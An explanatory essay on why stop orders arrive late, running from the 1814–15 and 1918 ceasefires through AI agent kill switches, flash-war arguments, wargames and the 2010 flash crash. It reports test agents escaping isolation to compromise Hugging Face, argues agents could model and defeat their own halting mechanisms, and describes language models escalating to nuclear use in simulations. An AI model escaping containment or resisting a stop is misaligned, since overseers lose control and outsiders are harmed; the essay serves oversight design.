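# When AI agents act faster than an order to stop can reach them

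## What a stop order is and how long it takes to work

A stop order is an instruction from a person or a machine to stop an ongoing activity, such as a ceasefire or an engineer's command to shut down a faulty program. Stop orders take time to work because someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the activity, get the order to whoever or whatever is carrying it out, and wait for the activity to end. The stop delay is the time from the start of the problem to the last unwanted action. The actions completed during that delay are the overshoot.

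Engineers and lawyers have recently taken up the problem because of AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent can send an email or delete a file faster than a person can read what it did, and many agents can work at once. If they act faster than a stop order can reach them, much of the damage is done by the time the order arrives. People disagree about what this implies and how fast agents are. Wars are a good place to start because the delays in stopping them lasted hours or months and the dates were recorded.

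### Two ceasefires

On 24 December 1814, British and American diplomats signed the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812. Fifteen days later, on 8 January 1815, a British army attacked Andrew Jackson's troops outside New Orleans. The American Battlefield Trust's *The Battle of New Orleans* puts the casualties at 2,034 British and 62 American.

Slow news of the peace only partly explains why the armies fought on 8 January, because there was not yet an order to stop. Article 1 of the treaty, in the text printed in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, ends hostilities only "as soon as this Treaty shall have been ratified by both parties". Article 11 makes the treaty binding once the two governments have exchanged their ratifications. Britain ratified on 27 December, but the United States could not ratify until it had the document. Britain chose to keep fighting until then.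 According to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Treaty of Ghent*, Britain proposed the ratification condition to press the Americans into accepting quickly. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* explains that the British official who brought the treaty over had instructions to stop hostilities only if the Americans ratified it unchanged.

Most of the wait, though, was the sea voyage. According to the National Park Service's *War's End*, the ship left on 2 January and reached New York on 11 February. The Senate approved the treaty on 16 February, and the two sides exchanged ratifications the next day. The voyage took 40 of the 55 days between signing and exchange. Without it, the other steps would still have taken 15 days and ended on 8 January, the day of the battle.

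The order then had to travel back out, and the negotiators had planned for the delay. Article 2 required both governments to send orders to cease hostilities immediately after ratification. It also set a series of deadlines, later for more distant seas, after which each side had to give back any ship it captured. The deadlines determined who kept captured ships when a captain had not heard about the order, but they did not permit anyone to go on fighting.

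| Waters | Days after ratification | Deadline, counted from 17 February 1815 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coast of North America between 23° and 50° north, out to 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Seas, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
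| Elsewhere south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 | 17 June |

In effect, this is a table of estimated delivery times, and some of the estimates were good. The treaty allowed 30 days for the Gulf of Mexico, and Jackson learned of the ratification in New Orleans on 15 March, after 26 days, according to the National Park Service's *Timeline* of the Gulf campaign. Ships at sea were harder to reach. On 20 February, the American frigate Constitution captured two British warships off Madeira, three days after the exchange and well within the 30 days allowed for those waters. Her crew did not learn of the peace until 28 April, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Constitution Capture of Cyane and Levant*.

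The war's last naval action came on 30 June, 133 days after the exchange and past every deadline in the table. In the strait between Java and Sumatra, the American sloop Peacock met the Nautilus, a smaller British vessel of the East India Company. The British knew of the peace and told the American captain, Lewis Warrington. He suspected a trick, demanded that they lower their flag, and fired when they refused, killing or wounding fifteen men, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) i*. In the USS Constitution Museum's more critical account, *A Parting Shot* (2015), British sailors already aboard his ship claimed to have President Madison's proclamation as proof, and Warrington still wanted a fight. In both accounts, Warrington had heard of the peace from the enemy before he fired but did not accept the news. An American court of inquiry later cleared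 him.

A century later, news of a ceasefire could travel quickly, and the delay before it took effect was deliberate. Allied and German delegates signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 soon after 5 a.m. Its first clause, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Conditions of the Armistice Concluded With Germany*, ended hostilities by land and air six hours after the signing. Two accounts give different reasons for choosing that interval. *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), on the British government's history blog, says it gave the news time to reach the combatants, though the news went round Europe within the hour. That left about five hours to spare, some of which may have been needed to get the news from headquarters to the forward trenches. In PBS's *Bloody Resolution to WWI Remembered on Veterans Day*, the historian Joseph Persico says the Allied commander, Marshal Foch, had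 given the Germans 72 hours to sign, and the ceasefire began when that ultimatum expired.

Setting a fixed hour made some sense, because a unit that laid down its arms on hearing the news would have been exposed to an enemy who had not heard. But the blog counts nearly 11,000 dead, missing and injured on 11 November, more than on D-Day in 1944, and over 3,500 of them were American. *The horrible absurd end of the war to end all wars* (Rodricks, 2021) cites Persico's estimate of 10,944 casualties, including 2,738 deaths, and assigns them all to the hours between signing and ceasefire. That would mean more than 1,800 casualties for each hour of waiting. This rate is best read as an upper bound, because the blog gives nearly the same total for the whole day. The British war graves commission counts 863 Commonwealth deaths on that date, and the History Learning Site notes that these include men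 who died of earlier wounds.

The clause also did not require anyone to fight until 11 a.m. General Pershing, who commanded the American forces and disapproved of the armistice, did not tell his commanders to suspend new attacks, so each decided for himself, and some attacked. Congress later called Pershing to a hearing to explain the deaths.

In East Africa, the order to stop was late because it was hard to deliver. The German commander there, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, had spent four years evading the British, so they did not know how to get a message to him. On 10 November, before the armistice was signed, the General Staff in London asked its own force for the quickest way to reach him. A telegram to East Africa took between a couple of hours and a day, and then somebody had to find him. The two sides fought again on 12 November. According to the National Army Museum, von Lettow-Vorbeck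 agreed to a ceasefire on 14 November. He formally surrendered on 25 November.

### The four parts of the delay

These cases suggest a way of dividing the stop delay, *T*, into four parts:

*T* = noticing + deciding + sending + taking effect

Noticing lasts from the start of the trouble until a person or a monitoring program detects it. This takes almost no time in a war, since everybody knows the war is on, but it can take a long time in software, because a misbehaving program often looks like one that is busy with normal work.

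Deciding runs from there until somebody with the power to stop the activity orders it to stop. This can take a long time even after people have noticed that something is wrong. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts the death of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was beside him, and anyone was free to press it. People saw him, and two pulled at him briefly, but surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The stop mechanism worked and caused almost none of the delay.

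With AI agents, it is less clear who may press the stop button. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Perez objects that the requirement leaves open who may order a stop and on what evidence. An operator who has to settle those questions during an emergency spends time deciding before any order can be sent. With the Treaty of Ghent, too, most of the time that seems to have been spent sending an order was spent deciding. The treaty crossed the Atlantic as a proposal, and there was no order to stop until the second government, whose consent was required, agreed to it.

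Sending is the time the order takes to reach whoever must obey it. Electronic messages are fast, yet a software stop order may take longer than its designers suppose. A common kill switch, meaning a control that lets an authorised person or system halt an agent or a set of agents, is a setting that the agent's program looks up before it acts. Pan, in *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, an engineer's essay on his own site, follows such a setting from the operator's keyboard to the agent:

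- The operator's change reaches the control system in about 200 milliseconds.
- Copies of the setting in other regions update within 1 to 3 seconds.
- A delivery network that holds temporary copies, to spare the central store, may go on serving the old value for 30 to 60 seconds.
- Each server running the agent asks for the current value only every so often, by default once in 60 seconds.
- A web page that calls the server may keep its own copy for another 30 to 60 seconds.

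If every wait is as long as it can be, the total delay is about three minutes. Pan's numbers are typical defaults, not measurements of a particular system. A team can cut the delay to a few seconds or less by pushing the change out to its servers instead of waiting for them to check for it. Pan argues that each default is sensible by itself but that nobody adds them up.

Taking effect covers the time between the arrival of the order and the last unwanted action. Trains need a certain distance to brake, and no rule can shorten it. Similarly, a payment request that an agent has already sent to a bank may complete even though the agent has halted. Warrington's broadside also belongs in this part. The order reached him but took effect only when he believed it, which is a reason for a stop order to carry proof of who issued it. According to Perez, agents differ from all earlier machines in that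 a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it, while a train resists a stop only through momentum. In that case, this part of the delay has no natural upper limit.

The parts add up, so shortening one can save at most the time that part took. A kill switch that works in one second saves very little time if nobody touches it for twenty minutes. Parts can also merge, as when a program combines noticing and deciding by halting an activity whenever a measured quantity crosses a limit.

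### Agents, networks and delegation

An ordinary chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can directly use tools such as a web browser, a file system or a means of running code, so it takes the action itself. Perez calls a system agentic if it can work out how to do a complicated job and then do it with little help from people. Some agents propose each step and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously and a person can only override them. The stop delay hardly matters for agents that wait for approval, because withholding approval is enough to stop them, but it matters more as the person moves from approving steps to watching them.

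An agent network is a set of agents that pass tasks or messages to one another, under one operator or several. Such networks can form unintentionally. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking skills with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate, organised a message board and broke out to the open internet, and that about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This delay is a problem for a stop order, because Hugging Face could see the intrusion but had no control over the agents, and their operator, OpenAI, did not yet know that they were its own.

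Delegation is one agent starting another agent or handing it a task. Suppose a company asks an agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent may start one agent to search for prices and another to write to the candidates, and the one that writes may start a separate agent for each reply. If the operator then halts only the original agent, the rest may carry on because the order was not sent to them. An orphaned task is work that continues after the agent or process that started it has been stopped. Similarly, an army on the move is hard to reach with orders, and a detachment that has left its headquarters is harder to reach, as the search for von Lettow-Vorbeck showed.

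### Overshoot

If an activity completes *r* actions a second and the stop delay is *T* seconds, the overshoot is

*N* = *rT*

Some of those actions do no lasting harm, because somebody can reverse them. An irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone at an acceptable cost after it completes. If *q* is the share of actions of this kind, the irreversible overshoot is

*qN* = *qrT*

Only some of the harm done in the late fighting of 1815 could be reversed. Article 1 of the Treaty of Ghent required Britain to hand back any place it captured after the signing, including Fort Bowyer near Mobile, which its troops took in February. Warrington returned the Nautilus the day after he captured her. But nothing could reverse the deaths in both actions or the loss of a leg by the Nautilus's commander, Charles Boyce.

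As an invented example, suppose a network of agents carries out 1,000 actions a second in total, the stop delay is 60 seconds, and 1% of the actions are irreversible. Then *N* = 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 actions, of which 600 are irreversible. A 60-second delay is not especially pessimistic, because a single once-a-minute check of the kind Pan describes can take that long, not counting the time needed to notice a problem and decide to stop.

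| Illustrative case | Actions a second | Stop delay | Irreversible share | Overshoot | Irreversible overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1,000 | 60 s | 1% | 60,000 | 600 |
| Order works ten times faster | 1,000 | 6 s | 1% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Nobody acts for an extra 20 minutes | 1,000 | 1,260 s | 1% | 1,260,000 | 12,600 |
| Slower network | 10 | 60 s | 1% | 600 | 6 |
| Fewer irreversible actions | 1,000 | 60 s | 0.01% | 60,000 | 6 |

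The last two rows show the same irreversible overshoot, reached in different ways, neither of which involves a faster stop order. At 1,000 actions a second, the four parts of the delay would have to total no more than one millisecond to limit the overshoot to a single action.

The same product explains why more can happen during a short delay than during a long one. In the 55 days between the signing at Ghent and the exchange of ratifications, the armies fought one major land battle. The delay in the agent example is about 79,000 times shorter, yet it allows 60,000 actions because the rate is several billion times higher. *T* alone is therefore not enough to tell which situation was more dangerous. *N* is not enough either, because it measures how much happens before the stop, and the harm depends on what the actions are. The one battle caused more than 2,000 casualties, while 600 irreversible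 actions might be 600 emails that somebody regrets. Pan avoids this problem by counting money. An agent that calls a paid service 50 times a second at five cents a call costs $2.50 for every extra second it runs. He counts only from the moment somebody decides to stop the agent, so his total is a minimum.

The simple formula also assumes that every agent stops at the same moment and that the rate stays constant. The first assumption fails when some agents stop late. Suppose 1,000 agents each act once a second, and 990 stop after a minute while 10 continue for an hour. The 990 complete 59,400 actions and the 10 complete 36,000, so the 10 late agents raise the total by more than half. The correct total for such a network is the sum of each agent's rate multiplied by its own delay. Using the longest delay for every agent would give 3.6 million actions, which is far too high.

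Agents that delegate by starting other agents can increase the rate of actions while the order is on its way, which breaks the assumption about the rate. If the network in the starting case doubled its rate every 20 seconds, it would complete about 202,000 actions in the minute instead of 60,000.

The value of *r* in the example, 1,000 actions per second, is an untested assumption, based on how people who worry about late stop orders often describe agents. It seems plausible partly because of automated trading, which largely drove the flash crash of 2010, when market prices fell and recovered within minutes. But a trading program can follow a fixed rule, while an agent has to run a large AI model to choose each action, which takes longer. Pan opens his essay with an agent that filed 1,200 wrong tickets and made 8,000 calls to a billing system in the 43 minutes before its kill switch took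 effect. He names neither the company nor the date, so the story is weak evidence, but the agent's rate works out at fewer than four actions a second. A thousand agents at that speed would together exceed 1,000 actions a second. The rate that matters is therefore the whole network's, which depends as much on how many agents are running as on how fast each one acts.

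## The view that orders to stop will arrive too late

Some military analysts fear that automated military systems will one day escalate a conflict faster than anyone can order them to stop. They call this a flash war, after the flash crash. The best-known advocate of this view is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own once somebody has switched them on. He set out the dangers in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He returned to them in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article for Foreign Policy, in his book *Army of None* (2018), and more recently in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that runs a podcast. *Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study of AI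 and deterrence, summarizes the literature on flash wars.

### The argument in five steps

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows:

1. A side that acts faster than its rival gains an advantage, so each side has a reason to speed up even if it would rather not.
2. Beyond a certain speed, people cannot approve or check each decision.
3. Opposed systems react to each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand.
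4. No third party has the power to halt both sides.
5. An exchange can therefore do serious harm before commanders on either side are able to intervene.

Scharre measures the danger by a weapon's damage potential, which is the damage it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person corrects it. Speed and delay both raise the damage potential, as they raise the overshoot in *N* = *rT*. But a weapon carries limited ammunition, so if it has *M* rounds, the overshoot is the smaller of *rT* and *M*.

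Suppose a launcher holds 16 missiles and fires one every five seconds, so it is empty after 80 seconds. If an order to stop takes 20 seconds to arrive, the launcher fires 4 missiles. If the order takes more than 80 seconds, the launcher fires all 16, so cutting the delay from two hours to two minutes would not prevent any launches. Scharre adds that identical weapons probably share any flaw in their software. Fifty of these launchers with the same fault would fire 800 missiles in the same 80 seconds.

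### The pressure to act faster

Machines already act faster than people in one narrow kind of fighting. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s countries have had air and missile defences that can fire automatically, because incoming missiles may leave too little time for a person to respond. He expects an arms race in speed to expand this domain. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

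Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, thinks people who expect this overlook what AI needs to work. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he describes machine learning as a way of making predictions from data. It works well when the data are plentiful and representative, and when people agree on what they want to do with the predictions. Companies can often meet both conditions, but armies seldom can, because wars are rare, enemies deceive each other, and commanders and politicians dispute the aims. Machine learning also works best when its subject changes slowly, so AI that made war change faster would make its own predictions worse. Lindsay expects that war at machine speed will never arrive.

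If Lindsay is right, military organisations will continue to set the pace of most fighting. Even if a machine recommends a strike within a second, the strike still has to wait while officers at headquarters work out what they want.

But Lindsay's argument is better evidence that automated forces will fight badly than that they will fight slowly. Work already assumed bad decisions when he posed his question, and a government might field such machines anyway if it thought its rival was about to. Lindsay also accepts that automation works on stable, well-defined problems, and he mentions systems already in use, such as armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. His objection is stronger against the idea of machines running a whole front, which Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours might take several decades.

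### Time for a person to decide

Whether people can still make decisions when events move fast depends partly on how much each person has to watch. On 17 April 1999, an American aircrew was steering a missile by the camera in its nose towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, with three seconds left, the weapons officer called out that he was ditching the missile and steered it into an empty field.

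In that incident, which Scharre retells, two people were watching one weapon. He compares the people who oversee high-speed trading to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a highway, who has a steering wheel but is really a passenger. He also cites chess, in which a person and a program playing together could, when he wrote, beat a program alone, but the person added nothing if each move had to come within 30 to 60 seconds.

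People who cannot prevent a failure may still be able to end it. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were involved in both decisions. The crews then regained control and halted the system. Scharre argues that a fully automatic Patriot could have shot down far more aircraft.

Some critics answer that speeding up one part of a decision need not shorten the rest. A contribution published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, contrasts two uses of AI. It could tell a soldier instantly whether a strike is lawful, or it could find the relevant evidence sooner and leave the soldier as long as before to think about it. Militaries can choose how to use the time they save. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, found that common fears about autonomous weapons either assumed capabilities beyond the technology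 of the time or overlooked the wider process by which militaries use force. It judged the real risk of what people feared to be low.

Distance also leaves time, because long-range missiles take minutes to arrive and troops and supplies take far longer. A decision made in a millisecond gains little when everything after it is slow. On this view, flash wars are likely only where weapons act almost at once, as in cyber operations and short-range combat. A nuclear-armed government that could still retaliate after an attack has an extra reason to wait, because waiting gives it more chances to discover a false alarm. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise concludes that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on this ability to retaliate.

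A false alarm in September 1983 gives some support to both sides. A new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. A missile's long flight gave him time to think, though only minutes. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, objected that a modern language model might consider the same context that Petrov did. Scharre accepts that AI systems may come to understand the consequences of their actions, but he would rather not rely on it.

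Even a commander who has several minutes may not really decide. In *Preventing a flash war*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several defences. The commander has no time to verify the report and may have to trust the machine's judgment. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly warns of commanders under pressure choosing among options that an algorithm generated.

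Defenders of the argument add that a fast conflict can set off a slower one. If an automated cyber operation strayed into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival might mistake it for the start of a first strike. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument, because the worst harm would then come from a later human decision, and a warning or an explanation might still arrive in time to change it.

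### Reactions nobody tested

Neither side can rehearse against the other's software, because both keep their software secret. Tests can miss even conditions that everyone knows about. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters first flew across the International Date Line, all their onboard computer systems shut down.

Lindsay revives a related warning from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, sometimes by programmers flown to ships by helicopter, and that a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Lindsay takes this as a reason to doubt that anyone can build such systems. If a government builds one anyway, Parnas's argument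 becomes a reason to share Scharre's fear.

Still, an untested reaction may not escalate. If each move in an exchange is *k* times as strong as the one before, the strength changes by a factor of *k*ⁿ after *n* further moves. When *k* is 1.1 and the sides make one move an hour, the exchange takes about seven hours to double, which gives people time to notice. At one move a second, it grows about 300-fold during a 60-second delay in stopping it. But if *k* is 0.9, the same 60 moves reduce it to less than 0.2% of its original strength. Faster moves make an exchange grow or shrink more before a stop takes effect, so the argument also needs a reason to expect *k* to be greater than 1.

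Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that a system designed to win the battle in front of it may rate escalation as the best immediate move. If both sides' systems escalate, both sides end up worse off. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, since each player does better by betraying the other, but mutual betrayal is worse for both than cooperation. Scharre gave 80,000 Hours a different reason that machines might escalate. Soldiers can follow a vague order, such as to defend themselves but not start a war, and he is not sure that machines can.

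### Stopping both sides

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but war has, in Scharre's words, "no arbiter to call 'time out'". Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a substitute, created by treaty. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. Every military AI system would contain a circuit breaker that paused or scaled back attacks if the measure rose too fast. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

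An aggressor might seize what it wanted while staying below the limit. The three authors answer that the measure could include subtler forms of aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They would also accept losing a skirmish if that prevented a wider war.

Cheating is a harder problem, since each government would have to trust that its rival's weapons contained the breaker. Fukuda (2020), writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, expects arms control to be much harder for these systems than for nuclear weapons, partly because many of them are only software. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, favors work with the most important states, and confidence-building measures between them, over broad multilateral agreements. This approach has a modest precedent. Presidents Biden and Xi publicly resolved to keep people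 in control of nuclear launches, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that funded some of the earlier talks.

Enemies can stop fighting without an arbiter, as they did in 1815 and 1918 by agreeing to end it themselves. An arbiter mainly saves time, since it can act without waiting for the two sides to negotiate or to believe each other. In 1983, the Soviets could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched its missiles, but Scharre notes that an attacker would have denied it. The lack of an arbiter therefore matters much more in a fight that lasts seconds than in one that lasts weeks.

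### Evidence from wargames

Nobody has fought a flash war, so the nearest thing to direct evidence comes from wargames, in which people or AI models act out a crisis. Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asian crisis in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and used this to signal resolve. One of RAND's main findings was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

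Fukuda retells the game move by move, and speed seems to play little part in his account. Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned cargo ship, then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

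Fukuda blames the escalation on moves that the other side could not interpret and on the sense that attacking machines with nobody aboard would have few consequences. In his account, people chose to sink the submarine after watching several provocations, so commanders had time to step in before the harm was done. The game better supports the claim about competitive pressure, because the side that kept people in charge of decisions escalated less but lost the initiative. It was also an exploratory game with human players, who cannot reproduce an exchange that lasts milliseconds. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the value of a game played only once or twice lies partly in how the players reason, and Fukuda's account is more informative about that reasoning than RAND's one-line finding about speed.

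Wargames since then have continued to depict the danger, but they haven't measured speed. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which Keating and a group of Washington staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. He uses the game's story to illustrate how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis spin out of control. Because the story was scripted, it shows how specialists picture the danger but not how likely it is.

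Other researchers have replaced the players with AI models, which tests whether *k* is greater than 1. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a simulation in which all five language models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports Kenneth Payne's finding that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations.

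League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference between the studies mattered. If the objective did, then whoever writes a system's goal influences escalation before anyone needs to order a stop. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that contests between language models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate.

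### An army and an agent network

The comparison with AI agents works best when the agents have several owners. If two companies' agents bargain with each other, each company can halt only its own. Neither has tested its agents against the other's, and there is no exchange between them that could halt both. Commanders normally know which weapons are theirs, but an owner may fail to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did at first after the Hugging Face intrusion.

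But stopping before the other side does is usually less dangerous for a company than it was for soldiers on the morning of the 1918 armistice. A company that halts its purchasing agents loses some business, and the other company's agents have nothing to react to. Either side can therefore end a runaway negotiation without an arbiter or a treaty. Stopping does not help the victim of an attack, because the attacker's agents carry on regardless.

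Agents under a single operator are even less like an army. Armies have ranks because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, as Scharre explained to 80,000 Hours, and each rank takes time to pass an order on. An operator can avoid that delay by cutting off something every agent needs, such as their servers, the passwords that let them into other systems, or the AI model that chooses their actions. Von Lettow-Vorbeck's troops could keep fighting when nobody could reach them, but an agent that loses its model cannot choose another action. Agents that share a model may all fail in the same way at once, as Scharre feared of identical weapons, but the operator can also stop them all by cutting off that one model. This advantage shrinks if the agents can get servers, passwords or a model from somewhere else.

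Soldiers can also judge an order before they obey it. Scharre points out that troops who heard a radio order to attack their own side would probably dismiss it as an enemy trick, while an autonomous system lacks the flexibility to ignore orders. But the same judgment can lead people to disregard a genuine order to stop, as it did when Warrington refused to believe in the peace. A simple program that halts whenever it receives the right signal is easier to stop than a captain who doubts the order. An agent built on a language model may be harder to stop than such a program because it has to interpret an order that reaches it as text. It might take a real order for a trick or obey a forged one. Cutting off the agent's access avoids this problem because it works whatever the agent concludes.

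Agents can also keep doing harm for longer than the launcher in the earlier example, which ran out of ammunition after 80 seconds. Any order after that was worthless because the damage was done. An agent keeps acting until it finishes its task or reaches a limit somebody set, such as a maximum spend. If it has no such limit, an order that arrives after two minutes can still prevent most of the harm it would have done in two hours.

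## The view that halts must be automatic

If people are too slow to order a stop, a machine could do it instead. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when a measure, usually a price, crosses a set limit. Some engineers want the same kind of rule for AI agents.

With a circuit breaker, nobody has to decide anything during the emergency, because someone set the limit in advance. If the breaker sits where the actions pass through, the order to stop is also sent and takes effect quickly.

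A breaker's weakness is that it reacts only to the quantity its designers chose, so it misses trouble that doesn't affect that quantity and trips on harmless activity that does. Two well-documented cases come from American markets. In 2010 a breaker paused a collapsing market for five seconds. In 2012 a broker that had no breaker ran faulty software for 45 minutes.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

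The flash crash of 2010 began with one large sale, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American trading in futures and shares. Share prices had been falling on bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, owned by CME Group.

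The company used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is sensible if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But some of the first buyers that afternoon were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold what they had bought, and the price fell by about 3%. Then they began to trade contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

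Every resale counted as volume, so reselling raised the selling target of the fund's program just as the real buyers ran out. Suppose trading rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 because firms keep reselling the same contracts. The program's target rises from 1,800 a minute to 9,000, although no new buyers have arrived. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings.

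At 2:45:28 the exchange's software, called Stop Logic, paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Stop Logic guards against price collapses caused by chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and so on. Stop Logic calculates whether the waiting stop orders would move the price more than six index points, which was then about 0.6%. If so, it briefly stops matching buyers with sellers, but traders can still enter, change or cancel orders.

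When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. In slides shown at a joint meeting that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) said the rebound began with the pause. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. By FOW's figures, it had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, which leaves about 40,000 for the five and a half minutes after it. The program therefore sold almost three times as fast while prices were rising as it had while they were falling. The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, and nobody had to identify the seller first.

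One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. Prices had fallen so far that buyers might have come back a few seconds later anyway. CME Group credits the pause with the rally, but it has an interest in promoting its own software. The timing still suggests a connection, and regulators, who had no stake in the software, also put the turning point at the pause.

### Where the pause did not reach

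Stop Logic could pause trading only on CME's exchange. Shares in individual companies traded on several other exchanges and many private venues, and at about 2:45 some of them began a collapse of their own. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares also had automatic halts, and many of their programs switched off when prices moved beyond preset limits so that people could check whether the prices were real. Each halt protected the firm that made it, but together the halts left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell those shares were matched with stub quotes, which are bids as low as a penny that firms had posted as placeholders and never expected anyone to accept.

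The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

CME's pause stopped both buyers and sellers. The firms' halts made the fall worse because they removed the usual buyers while everyone else could keep selling.

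The New York Stock Exchange had its own brake, the liquidity replenishment point, which briefly took a fast-moving share out of automatic trading. The regulators' slides list an increase in these between 2:00 and 2:30. But other venues could still trade the share, so an order held up in New York could go elsewhere.

There was also a circuit breaker for the whole market, but it never triggered. It required the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies to fall 10% from the previous day's close, and the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because the rule ignored falls of that size after 2:30 p.m. The Dow also covered too few companies to reflect most of the individual collapses.

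### The dispute over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the trading industry did not believe the regulators' explanation. CME Group defended the fund. The fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund made less than 5% of all sales.

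That last figure conflicts less with the regulators' account than it seems. The program aimed for 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its sales would have been only 4.5% of the current minute's. But CME makes a good point about the rally. If the market could absorb 40,000 contracts after the pause, the sale alone cannot explain the crash, and the disappearance of buyers must have been a large part of the cause.

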